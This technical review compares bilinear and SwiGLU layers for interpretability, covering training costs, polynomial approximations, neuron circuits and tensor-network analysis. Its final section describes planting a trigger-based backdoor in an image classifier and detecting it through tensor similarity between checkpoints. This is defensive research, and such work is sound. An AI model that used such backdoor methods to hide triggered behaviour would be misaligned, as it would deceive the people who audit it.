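A loss gap that is small in small models may be larger in big ones. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token. Squared ReLU computes ReLU(z)², which is the same as a ReGLU neuron with two identical weight vectors. Its training loss was 0.42% higher than SwiGLU's in the smallest model and 0.99% higher in the largest, which was trained on a trillion tokens. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% difference in loss is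 equivalent to 20% to 25% of pretraining, or 15% to 20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower steps.

Unlike a bilinear layer, squared ReLU has only one direction per neuron and is zero for negative inputs, so the same trend may not apply to bilinear layers. But the example shows that a small gap can become a large one as scale increases. If the bilinear layer's 6% gap grew by the same factor, it would be about 14%.

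The older loss gaps are also hard to convert into an equivalent amount of compute or data. In the power law that Loshchilov and Ginsburg use as a reference, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054. By that rule, the bilinear layer's gap would correspond to about 15% of compute in Shazeer's experiment and 10% in the retest by Narang and colleagues. In the TinyStories experiment, however, a larger gap of 1.2% corresponded to only 6% of the data. The conversion depends on the model and the dataset, so these numbers are only evidence that the true figure could be above 6%.

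Tuning could move the result in either direction. Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the training settings fixed, and Riggs used settings from code tuned for another model. A bilinear layer might do best with a different learning rate or different starting weights. When Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of an unrelated architecture, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, a change 15 times as large as the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in the same study. A fair test would tune both types of layer at several sizes and compare the best results.

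### Paying 4%, 6% or 10% more

Suppose a bilinear model always needed the same percentage of extra training to match SwiGLU. The table shows what this would mean for a training run that costs $100 million and takes 90 days. The fourth column uses the same power law to estimate how much higher the loss would be if the budget stayed fixed. The last column gives the time needed to make up the difference if the developer's training methods become twice as efficient every year.

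| Overhead | Extra cost | Extra time | Higher loss at the same budget | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4 million | 4 days | 0.2% | 3 weeks |
| 6% | $6 million | 5 days | 0.3% | 1 month |
| 10% | $10 million | 9 days | 0.5% | 7 weeks |

The extra training needed is modest, and a bilinear model takes no more compute to run than a SwiGLU model of the same size. If a developer made up the difference in performance with a larger model instead, every use would take more compute.

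Finding 6% more data may be harder than paying for 6% more computing. Loshchilov and Ginsburg had about 500 billion unique tokens, so their trillion-token run used most of them at least twice, and they found that repeated tokens helped less than new ones. A developer who has already used all the good data would therefore need more than 6% extra training to make up a 6% loss in data efficiency.

The risk of an untested design could easily outweigh the overhead. If switching to bilinear layers brought a one-in-five chance of losing half of a training run to instability, the expected loss would be 10% of the run. Small trial runs could reduce this risk, but they would miss problems that appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens. The developer would also have to retune the training settings and perhaps write new kernels.

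Whether the benefits justify the loss in performance depends on what the model is for. Riggs doubts that companies would use fully bilinear networks for their most capable models if they scaled much worse, say by 50%, but sees a use for them in narrower tasks where reliability matters more, such as driving a car. Smaller models cost less to train, so even a large percentage overhead might be affordable for these tasks. Riggs also warns that training a network to be easy to interpret would reduce its performance further. The published figures don't include this further loss because they come from models trained only to predict text.

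## SwiGLU: the gated layers already in use

Most current language models have SwiGLU layers. To use the bilinear analysis on these models, researchers have to treat the swish as a correction to a product, remove it by further training, or approximate it. Others leave the layer as it is and study its neurons one at a time.

### A product with a soft switch

A SwiGLU neuron has the value (w·x) swish(z), where z = v·x is the gate's input and w and v are the neuron's rows of W and V. The table compares swish(z) with ReLU(z) and with z/2 + z²/4, the first two terms of swish's Taylor series around zero.

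| z | swish(z) | ReLU(z) | z/2 + z²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.015 | 0 | 6 |
| −3 | −0.142 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | −0.189 | 0 | −0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 5.985 | 6 | 12 |

When z is far from zero, the neuron is almost exactly bilinear or almost off, depending on the sign. Near zero, its value is about

½(w·x)(v·x) + ¼(w·x)(v·x)².

The first term is half the output of a bilinear neuron. The second multiplies three linear functions of x, so it can involve three features at once. The second term is a tenth the size of the first at z = 0.2 and half the size at z = 1.

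A SwiGLU layer can therefore approximate any bilinear layer as closely as we like. For example, dividing V by 100 keeps the gates' inputs near zero, and multiplying P by 200 restores the size of the output. Bilinear layers can't reproduce the switch, however.

ReGLU, which uses a ReLU in place of the swish, is easier to describe exactly. Each neuron outputs (w·x)(v·x) on one side of the flat boundary v·x = 0, where its gate is open, and zero on the other. Queiruga points out that a neuron with an open gate is a quadratic function of its input. Between boundaries, the layer equals a bilinear layer made up of the neurons whose gates are open, so it has an interaction matrix and eigenvectors for every output direction.

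Each region between boundaries has its own matrix, though. At width 512, the boundaries of 2,048 neurons can divide the input space into about 10^498 regions. Crossing one boundary adds or removes a single neuron, which changes the interaction matrix only slightly, but two unrelated texts may differ in hundreds of gates. SwiGLU smooths out the boundaries, and its gate differs from ReGLU's by at most 0.28, at z = ±1.28.

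### The part that stays bilinear

One piece of the bilinear analysis carries over to SwiGLU exactly. Since sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(−z) add up to 1, swish(z) − swish(−z) = z for every z. If f is a SwiGLU layer without biases, it follows that

f(x) + f(−x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

For example, a SwiGLU neuron with w·x = 2 and v·x = 3 outputs about 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x, which add up to 2 × 3 = 6. So the bilinear tensor computed from a SwiGLU layer's weights gives the sum of the layer's outputs at opposite inputs. The same holds for ReGLU and GEGLU.

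The tensor gives no information about the difference f(x) − f(−x). For ReGLU, this difference is P((Wx) ⊙ |Vx|), which can't be written as a fixed list of pair weights because of the absolute value. A language model runs the layer on x alone, so the half that the tensor describes exactly doesn't determine any single output.

Different SwiGLU neurons can also have the same tensor. The table shows four such neurons, all evaluated on an input with w·x = 2 and v·x = −3.

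| Neuron | Bilinear value | SwiGLU value |
|---|---|---|
| w as value, v as gate | −6 | −0.28 |
| The two vectors swapped | −6 | −5.28 |
| Both vectors with their signs flipped | −6 | −5.72 |
| w doubled, v halved | −6 | −1.09 |

None of these changes affects any entry of the symmetrized tensor, but they change the SwiGLU neuron's value by a factor of up to 20. The tensor alone therefore does not determine which neuron the layer contains.

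Swish also complicates adding up neurons. The two neurons (a − b)·a and (a + b)·b, from the section on Sharkey's proposal, have ab terms that cancel, so as a bilinear layer they show no interaction between a and b. With a swish on the second factor of each, those terms become −b·swish(a) + a·swish(b), which still cancel when a and b are equal but add up to about 8.1 when a = 3 and b = −3. Because each neuron applies its own swish, one can no longer merge the neurons and analyze only their sum. *Weight-based Decomposition* argues that elementwise nonlinearities in general tie the analysis to individual neurons and prevent researchers from rewriting the layer in terms of features.

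### Turning off the gate in TinyLlama

Pearce and colleagues tried to remove the switch from a model that already had one. They used a version of swish with an adjustable parameter β:

swish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz).

swish_β is the usual swish at β = 1, resembles GELU at about β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so swish_β(z) = z/2 and the layer is bilinear, with a factor of ½ that P can absorb. Lowering β to 0 therefore turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one without changing the shape of any matrix.

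The model was TinyLlama-1.1B, which was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. Using a single graphics card, Pearce and colleagues lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The total of 400 million tokens is about 0.013% of the number used in pretraining.

They used web text from FineWeb, while TinyLlama's original data was a different mixture that included code. To separate the effect of the new data from that of the new layer, they also trained a copy on the same text with its gates intact. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's, so its perplexity was about 5% higher. This gap is at least three times the one between bilinear and SwiGLU models trained from scratch, but it was still shrinking when training stopped, and they had tried only one schedule for β.

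The schedule for lowering β may not matter much. In the earlier workshop experiment, one run started with β set to zero and another lowered it gradually. Both had reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens. This is a little surprising, because an abrupt switch changes some neurons' outputs a lot. For example, the output of a neuron with w·x = 2 and v·x = −3 goes from −0.28 to −3.

Pearce and colleagues show that conversion takes little compute, and they report the converted model's loss, but they don't compare its features or circuits with the original's. These may differ, because further training can change any of the weights, and because neurons that were almost off on most inputs now contribute all the time. As with transcoders and other copies, a circuit found in the converted model is only a hypothesis about the original. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the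 converted model and accepting the higher loss.

### Approximating a trained layer with a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, look for the polynomial closest to a trained network, without changing the network. Which polynomial is closest depends on how the inputs are distributed, so they assume a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. This choice adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two facts.

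The method is ordinary least-squares regression, computed from formulas instead of data. The linear approximation comes from regressing the layer's output on its inputs, and the quadratic one from adding all pairwise products of the inputs as extra variables. If the layer's inputs are normally distributed, each neuron's input is too, and the averages used in the regression reduce to one-dimensional integrals.

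The best linear approximation of a ReLU neuron has the neuron's own input weights, multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on, plus a constant. If the neuron's input z has mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear approximation explains 73% of the variance of ReLU(z), and the best quadratic, 0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z², explains 97%.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They modeled the images as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit. People find samples from this mixture hard to tell from real digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on this distribution.

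That figure came partly from the formulas and partly from training. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 pairwise products, so the exact quadratic solution for the mixture needed too much computation. Instead, the problem was solved for independent standard normal pixels, and training on samples from the mixture then improved the result.

They also checked whether the approximations capture what the network relies on by removing the linear approximation's most important input directions from every image. With four directions removed, the original ReLU network's accuracy was below 50%. With ten removed, it was close to chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence for the linear part, but the test did not use the quadratic part.

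The formulas also cover gated layers, but the MNIST test does not. We can calculate the best quadratic approximation to a single SwiGLU neuron if we assume that w·x and v·x are independent and normal with mean 0. It is the sum of a bilinear neuron at half strength and a linear function of x. The table gives the share of the neuron's variance that these two parts explain for different standard deviations of the gate's input.

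| Standard deviation of v·x | Bilinear part alone | Bilinear and linear parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 91% |
| 1 | 70% | 82% |
| 2 | 57% | 78% |
| Very large (same as ReGLU) | 50% | 82% |

A quadratic therefore fits a gated neuron less well than a plain ReLU neuron. The gate's curve is multiplied by another linear function, so describing the curve's bend takes cubic terms. Adding them would raise the last row to 98%, but a layer with 512 inputs has 22.5 million different three-way products, and the analysis would lose the eigenvectors that made the quadratic case convenient.

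For any input distribution symmetric around zero, the pair weights of the best quadratic approximation to a SwiGLU layer are exactly half the bilinear tensor. One could therefore compute the layer's eigenvectors today and know what they approximate. It is an open question how good the approximation is for a real language model, because its activations are neither normal nor symmetric, and nobody appears to have published a test.

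### Small circuits of neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that SwiGLU models need no replacement or approximation, because their neurons are readable enough. Arora and colleagues provide the most careful comparison with sparse autoencoders. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU layers, on pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

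The test fixes everything outside the circuit at its average value and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains. A second test fixes the circuit instead and checks that the preference disappears.

Arora and colleagues got much of their improvement over earlier work by treating the hidden units, before multiplication by P, as the layer's "neurons". Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the layer's output, after P. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that training tends to align the layer's computations with the hidden units because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. P then mixes the units, so this doesn't apply to the output entries. The multiplication in a bilinear layer also acts on each hidden unit separately, so its computations might align with the hidden units too.

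The other improvement was a better way of assigning credit, which freezes the sigmoid part of every swish, the attention patterns and the normalization. If the sigmoid's value on an input is s, freezing it turns the neuron into s(w·x)(v·x), a bilinear neuron with a fixed multiplier. Giving both factors full credit for the product would count it twice, so the method halves the credit that passes through each multiplication. Arora and colleagues then test the resulting circuit in the original model.

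With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, out of about 459,000 in the model at each token. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. For questions that ask for the capital of the state a city is in, there were also small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

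### Four combinations of signs

A gated neuron is harder to interpret than a ReLU neuron because both of its factors can be positive or negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that shows example texts for each of the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B, another SwiGLU model, on 20 million tokens and recorded the 16 strongest cases of each combination for every neuron.

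Gerstner and Schütze's main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output direction promotes the word "again". Both its value vector w and its gate vector v point away from "again". In 67.7% of cases, the gate's input v·x was positive and the value w·x was negative, although they had expected the two to have the same sign most of the time because w and v are similar.

| Gate's input | Value | Neuron's output | Strongest examples |
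|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Can be large, promotes "again" | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Can be large, suppresses "again" | The next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Small, suppresses "again" | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Small, promotes "again" | "Again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

The last row is the easiest to understand, but it covers only 17.3% of cases, and its outputs are small because swish never goes below −0.28. A tool that listed only the strongest positive outputs would show examples from the first row and miss the last. Gerstner and Schütze don't see an obvious connection between the second row and "again". The neuron may help other adverbs by suppressing a competitor.

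This is a single neuron chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't tell us how often small outputs carry the clearest meaning. The problem would remain in a bilinear layer, because a bilinear neuron also has four combinations of signs, and all four can produce large outputs. Reading bilinear neurons one at a time would therefore be at least as much work as reading SwiGLU neurons. The advantage of a bilinear layer is that it can be analyzed without reading its neurons individually.

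### How many neurons are readable

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, which has SwiGLU layers, have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate is based on two cases per neuron, positive and negative output, rather than GLUScope's four. Some of the essay's evidence doesn't bear directly on SwiGLU because it comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with ReLU convolutions and no gates.

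According to the essay, neurons that look polysemantic start with one meaning and extend to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call them unrelated. Cammarata describes the percentages as preliminary and says they depend on the minimum activation that counts and on what one regards as a single function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

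Shone and Dunlap studied what activates each neuron in the SwiGLU layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The gate is open only when the neuron's value is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by adding the negative of its output vector.

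Tigges and colleagues ran the most direct tests of whether such descriptions are correct, using descriptions that AI agents wrote for neurons in a Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token was harder. When the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with the predicted ones, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

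That 95% would probably be lower if the other passages were similar ones instead of random text. inneratom-ai raises a different concern, that the neurons may look selective because of how the Qwen model routes tokens. The model has expert layers, and a router decides which experts process each token, so a neuron in a chemistry expert would look very selective even if it responded to everything the expert received. In two other models of this type, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

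Neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Bilinear analysis has no comparable results on a large model.

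### Eight linear neurons at a time

A new type of layer keeps a switch but removes the curve. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposes a layer with a very large pool of neurons, from which a small gating network picks the eight with the highest scores. Each chosen neuron computes a linear function of the input, and the layer multiplies it by the neuron's score and adds the result to the output. (The full layer runs several of these selections in parallel.)

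Schug applies no elementwise nonlinearity to the scores or the neurons. Each active neuron therefore contributes a product, much as in a bilinear layer, and the only on/off step is selecting which neurons are active. For each selection, with the scores held fixed, the layer is a matrix of rank at most eight.

Adding a nonlinearity to the neurons made the language model worse. The table shows the test perplexity (lower is better) of models with 1.2 billion parameters.

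| Function applied to each neuron | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

In dense layers, the swish gives SwiGLU a small lead over the bilinear layer. In Schug's sparse models, it raises perplexity by about 13%, so a sparse selection of neurons can apparently do the switching by itself. These models also compared well with SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts models trained with the same amount of computation. The largest training run used 6 × 10^18 operations, about enough to train an ordinary model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasts at the scale of current models.

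To interpret the layer, Schug compares the neurons it selects at different tokens in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. If two tokens have similar scores, the layer applies similar matrices to them. The selections for characters' names formed a cluster near the one for pronouns, and the selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", the nearest matches were distant and had no apparent connection to it. These comparisons show which tokens the layer treats alike, but don't yet explain what the matrices compute.

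Like ReGLU and unlike a bilinear layer, the design has matrices that are exact for a given selection, but the selection depends on the input. There are far too many possible selections to examine them all, so Schug's method collects selections from example stories. Its explanations therefore depend on data.

### Statements about every input

Defenders of bilinear layers can accept nearly all of the evidence about neurons and still object that it comes from samples. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations in a set of texts may be wrong for kinds of text that the set didn't include. testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, in reply to the claims about readable neurons. A main reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate harmful behavior in new situations, and results that depend on the prompts examined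 are least reliable in those situations. Pearce and colleagues raise the same objection to transcoders.

The objection is right about individual descriptions but somewhat overstates the contrast with bilinear layers. A SwiGLU neuron's output direction is a column of P, so researchers know what direction the neuron can add to the residual stream for every input, and only its strength varies. They lack a short, exact account of how thousands of neurons combine.

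One can also prove limits on a SwiGLU layer's output, though weaker ones than for a bilinear layer. For example, a layer might have 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons with random weight vectors of length 1, and an output to which each neuron contributes with weight 1 or −1. For inputs of length 1, the largest eigenvalue limits the bilinear layer's output to about 3, and some input reaches that limit. Since |swish(z)| is never larger than |z|, a cruder limit applies to both kinds of layer. It is the most that W can stretch a vector times the most that V can, which here is 3 × 3 = 9.

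The bilinear limit is three times as tight in this example, and the eigenvector shows which input produces the largest output. But both limits apply to only one layer at a time and, like the bound for the negation circuit, may be much too loose for real inputs.

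## Analysing whole networks of bilinear layers

A language model has dozens of layers, but most analyses so far cover one layer at a time. Bilinear layers make it possible in principle to analyse the whole network at once. If every layer computes a polynomial of its input, so does the whole stack, and a single tensor describes it from input to output. That tensor is far too large to write down, so methods for whole networks must work out its properties from the small matrices that define it.

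### The degree doubles with every layer

A bilinear layer outputs sums of products of two inputs. A second layer multiplies pairs of these sums, so it outputs sums of products of four inputs, and a third layer gives products of eight. A stack of L layers therefore computes a polynomial of degree 2^L, which is 4,096 for 12 layers. Biases and a residual stream add terms of lower degree.

For two layers with symmetrized tensors S and S′, the tensor of the pair is

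T_ojklm = Σ_p Σ_q S′_opq S_pjk S_qlm.

At width 512, T has 512⁵ entries, or about 35 trillion. The six weight matrices used to compute it have 6.3 million entries in total if each layer has 2,048 neurons. Merging the entries of T that multiply the same four inputs in a different order would still leave 1.5 trillion. For 12 layers, the full tensor would have about 10^11,100 entries.

The formula for T is a small tensor network, and one can calculate many properties of T without computing its entries. An important one is the inner product of two networks' tensors, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose a second network has the layer tensors R and R′. We first compare every first-layer output p of one network with every first-layer output r of the other:

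G_pr = Σ_j Σ_k S_pjk R_rjk.

The inner product of the two full tensors is then

Σ_o Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r Σ_s S′_opq R′_ors G_pr G_qs.

Each step needs only one layer from each network and a 512 × 512 table, G. More layers just mean more steps. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this without building even the layer tensors. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two networks, each layer replaces G by

½ P₁[(W₁GW₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁GV₂ᵀ) + (W₁GV₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁GW₂ᵀ)]P₂ᵀ.

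G starts as the identity matrix, and the sum of its diagonal after the last layer is the inner product. The two terms in the square brackets come from symmetrizing, because W and V are interchangeable. With 2,048 neurons, a layer takes about 12 billion multiplications, which a graphics card does in a fraction of a second.

### Attention and normalization

A transformer with bilinear MLP layers is still not a polynomial, because its attention layers use a softmax. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with a product of two scores. The output at position i is

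Σ_j (q_i·k_j)(q′_i·k′_j) v_j,

where the queries q and q′, the keys k and k′ and the values v are all linear functions of the vectors at their positions. Each term has five factors, so the degree is 5, and an attention layer followed by an MLP layer multiplies the degree by ten.

Each weight is the product of two scores, so it can have any size and either sign, whereas softmax weights are positive and add up to 1. If three earlier tokens have first scores of 2, 1 and −1 and second scores of 1, −2 and −1, their weights are 2, −2 and 1. The second token's value is subtracted, and the third token's value is added even though both of that token's scores are negative.

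*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* points out that bilinear attention is also less expressive. For a text of n tokens, softmax attention can produce a table of attention weights with rank n, while a bilinear table has rank at most d², where d is the size of a head's queries. In return, the computation grows as nd³ instead of n²d, so bilinear attention needs less of it once n exceeds d², which is 16,384 tokens for d = 128. (Riggs gives 1,600, apparently by mistake.) This saving is separate from the additional training data that bilinear attention needs, which is about 4%.

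Normalization divides a vector by its size r, which is not a polynomial operation either. Riggs says that root-mean-square normalization can still count as part of a tensor network, but does not give the argument. A simple argument works for a bilinear layer B(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) without biases. The layer's output on x/r is B(x)/r², so the residual stream becomes x + B(x)/r². This has the same direction as r²x + B(x), and the next normalization removes the difference in length. Since r² is an average of squares, r²x + B(x) is a polynomial. With biases, the layer's output also contains terms divided by r, which is a square root, so this argument fails.

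Other designs avoid the problem. One design divides by an average size that stays fixed after training and can be folded into the weights. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained normalizes only once, just before the output, using a single number computed from the first token.

Some common components don't fit the algebra. Riggs's models normalize the queries and keys separately, and Riggs accepts that this small part is not a tensor network. Routers in models with expert layers are not polynomial, because they switch experts on and off. The softmax that turns the final scores into probabilities doesn't fit either, but it preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't interfere with analyzing them.

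### What happens when the input changes scale

Riggs lists scale invariance among the advantages of these networks. On this account, a direction in an early layer affects the same later components in the same ratios however strongly it is active. For a single bilinear layer without biases, that is correct:

B(ax) = a²B(x).

Every term grows by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. This also holds for a plain stack of such layers, where three layers multiply every term by a⁸.

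It fails with a residual stream, because scaling x by a turns x + B(x) into ax + a²B(x). The table shows one output entry to which x and the layer each contribute 1 at the original scale. The last column is for a layer that normalizes its input, so its contribution stays at 1.

| Scale a | From x | From the layer | Layer's share | Layer's share with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
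| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 9% |

With two layers and no normalization, the output has terms of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4. Doubling the input multiplies these terms by 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively, so different circuits dominate at different input scales.

ReLU layers handle rescaled inputs better than multiplicative layers do, so scale invariance is no reason to prefer multiplicative layers. Without biases, a ReLU layer f satisfies f(ax) = af(x) for any positive a. Multiplying x by a therefore multiplies both terms of x + f(x) by a, which keeps their proportions exactly the same. This also holds for any number of such layers in sequence.

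The claim came up in connection with steering, where researchers add a vector s to a model's activations to change its behavior. A commenter on Riggs's post suggested that a stronger steering vector would use the same pathways through a bilinear network, then withdrew the suggestion. Adding a vector is different from scaling the input. Let B(x, s) be the symmetrized mixed term, ½P((Wx) ⊙ (Vs) + (Ws) ⊙ (Vx)). Then

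B(x + αs) = B(x) + 2αB(x, s) + α²B(s).

If B(x), B(x, s) and B(s) are equal for some output, their terms are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 at α = 1 and 1 : 6 : 9 at α = 3. Some advantage remains, because the effect changes smoothly with α and no gates flip. Riggs notes that one can also calculate from the weights how s interacts with itself and with any other known direction.

### A three-layer classifier

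Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analysed a stack of bilinear layers as a whole in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their χ-net consists of an embedding matrix, several bilinear layers and an output matrix, with no residual stream. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1. Without this input, a three-layer network could compute only terms of degree 8, but most real problems depend on terms of lower degree.

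The table compares the accuracy of χ-nets of width 256 with that of ReLU networks on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers that is harder than MNIST. A linear model reaches only 23%.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Dooms and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that χ-nets retain equal accuracy, but their accuracy is 1.5 to 2.2 points lower at every depth. They also found that ReLU networks benefit from longer training, while χ-nets sometimes do not.

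To simplify a network, one might apply a singular value decomposition to each layer and drop the directions with small singular values. But a direction can have large weights in one layer and hardly matter, because the next layer almost ignores it. Dooms and colleagues therefore rank each hidden direction by how much it contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Their algorithm has three steps:

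1. Starting from the input, it splits each layer into a part whose outputs are orthonormal (at right angles and of length 1, as tensors) and a leftover matrix. It multiplies the leftover matrix into both inputs of the next layer, so the network's function stays the same.
2. Working back from the output, it computes a matrix for each hidden space that measures how much every direction there contributes to the full tensor. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new axes.
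3. It removes the axes with the smallest eigenvalues.

Dooms and colleagues also bound the error that truncation causes in the full tensor, but leave a bound on the loss to future work. An L-layer network contains 2^(L+1) − 1 copies of its hidden spaces when written out as a tree. To keep the tensor's relative error below 10%, each truncation may discard at most 1%/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the squared norm, which is 0.07% for three layers and about 0.0001% for 12.

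Unlike the inner-product recursion, this algorithm has to build each layer's tensor. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the width, and its memory use with the third. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would multiply the computation per layer by about 65,000, but memory would run out first.

On the three-layer model, the algorithm removed about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The table gives the effective number of dimensions in each hidden space, first from decomposing each layer alone and then from the whole-network method.

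| Hidden space | Each layer alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The low numbers are partly due to the constant input, since products with it make up about 90% of the norm in the first two layers. Without it, the effective number is about 14 in every layer. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so the first two layers mostly add up patterns from the image, such as edges and rough digit shapes. Only the third layer combines many patterns by multiplying them.

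That let Dooms and colleagues reuse the single-layer method. They computed the eigenvectors of the last layer for each digit and traced them back to the pixels through the linear parts of the first two layers. The top eigenvectors look like typical digits. The negative ones match strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 to make a 9. For one 3 that looked like a 9, the strongest contribution favored 9, but many small negative ones outweighed it.

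The decomposition improves on analyzing layers separately because it reveals the low rank and near-linearity, which the separate layers did not show. But the network was easy to interpret because it hardly used its depth. Two extra layers raised its accuracy by only 1.6 points, and the analysis treats them as almost linear. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complicated interactions across layers, which would be harder to interpret.

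### Comparing two networks

The recursion for inner products gives a way to tell whether two networks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine similarity of the two networks' tensors,

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (|A| |B|),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the inner product after symmetrizing and |A| is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. It lies between −1 and 1. For a single layer, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, because each function has only one symmetrized tensor.

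The layer with neurons (a − b)·a and (a + b)·b and the layer with neurons a·a and b·b both output a² + b², so their tensor similarity is 1. If we list each layer's weights as one vector, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.87. Swapping the order of the second layer's neurons lowers it to 0.29, even though the function stays the same.

The version used in the paper adds some terms to the inner product, which give it a second meaning. It then equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For one output with interaction matrices A and B,

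E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The left side averages products of four input entries. For such inputs, the average is the number of ways to match the four entries into equal pairs. Two of the three possible pairings link A with B and give tr(AB) each. The third pairs the entries within each matrix and gives the product of the traces. So one can calculate how well two networks agree on all Gaussian inputs without running either of them.

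The extra term changes the scores. For example, the plain cosine between x₁² and x₂² is 0 because their tensors have no nonzero entries in common. Their Gaussian similarity is ⅓ because neither function is ever negative, so their product has a positive average.

The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. Symmetrizing the full tensor would destroy the tree structure that makes the recursion fast, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrize each layer separately. One network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but their first layers share no terms, so the recursion gives a score of 0. A score of 1 still proves that the networks match up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ. The score therefore violates one of the paper's requirements, that moving part of a computation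 to another layer should not affect it.

### A hidden trigger and a late change

The most practical test involved a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on SVHN, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and changing their labels to 9. The network classified 96% of stamped images as 9s, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

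They compared checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the backdoor. The table gives the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher number means a clearer split.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
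| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Running the network on clean images barely reveals the change. Measuring tensor similarity reveals it without any images, and does so more clearly when restricted to the output for 9. Running the network on stamped images reveals the change most clearly, but requires knowing the trigger.

Picking out the 9 also uses knowledge that a defender wouldn't have. In a post about the work, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this cheating, though they say that attributing the change to parameters would mostly point to the 9. The 4 was also affected. A bigger limitation is that the method compares two versions of a network, so someone who receives only the finished model can't use it. Harmless further training also changes the tensor.

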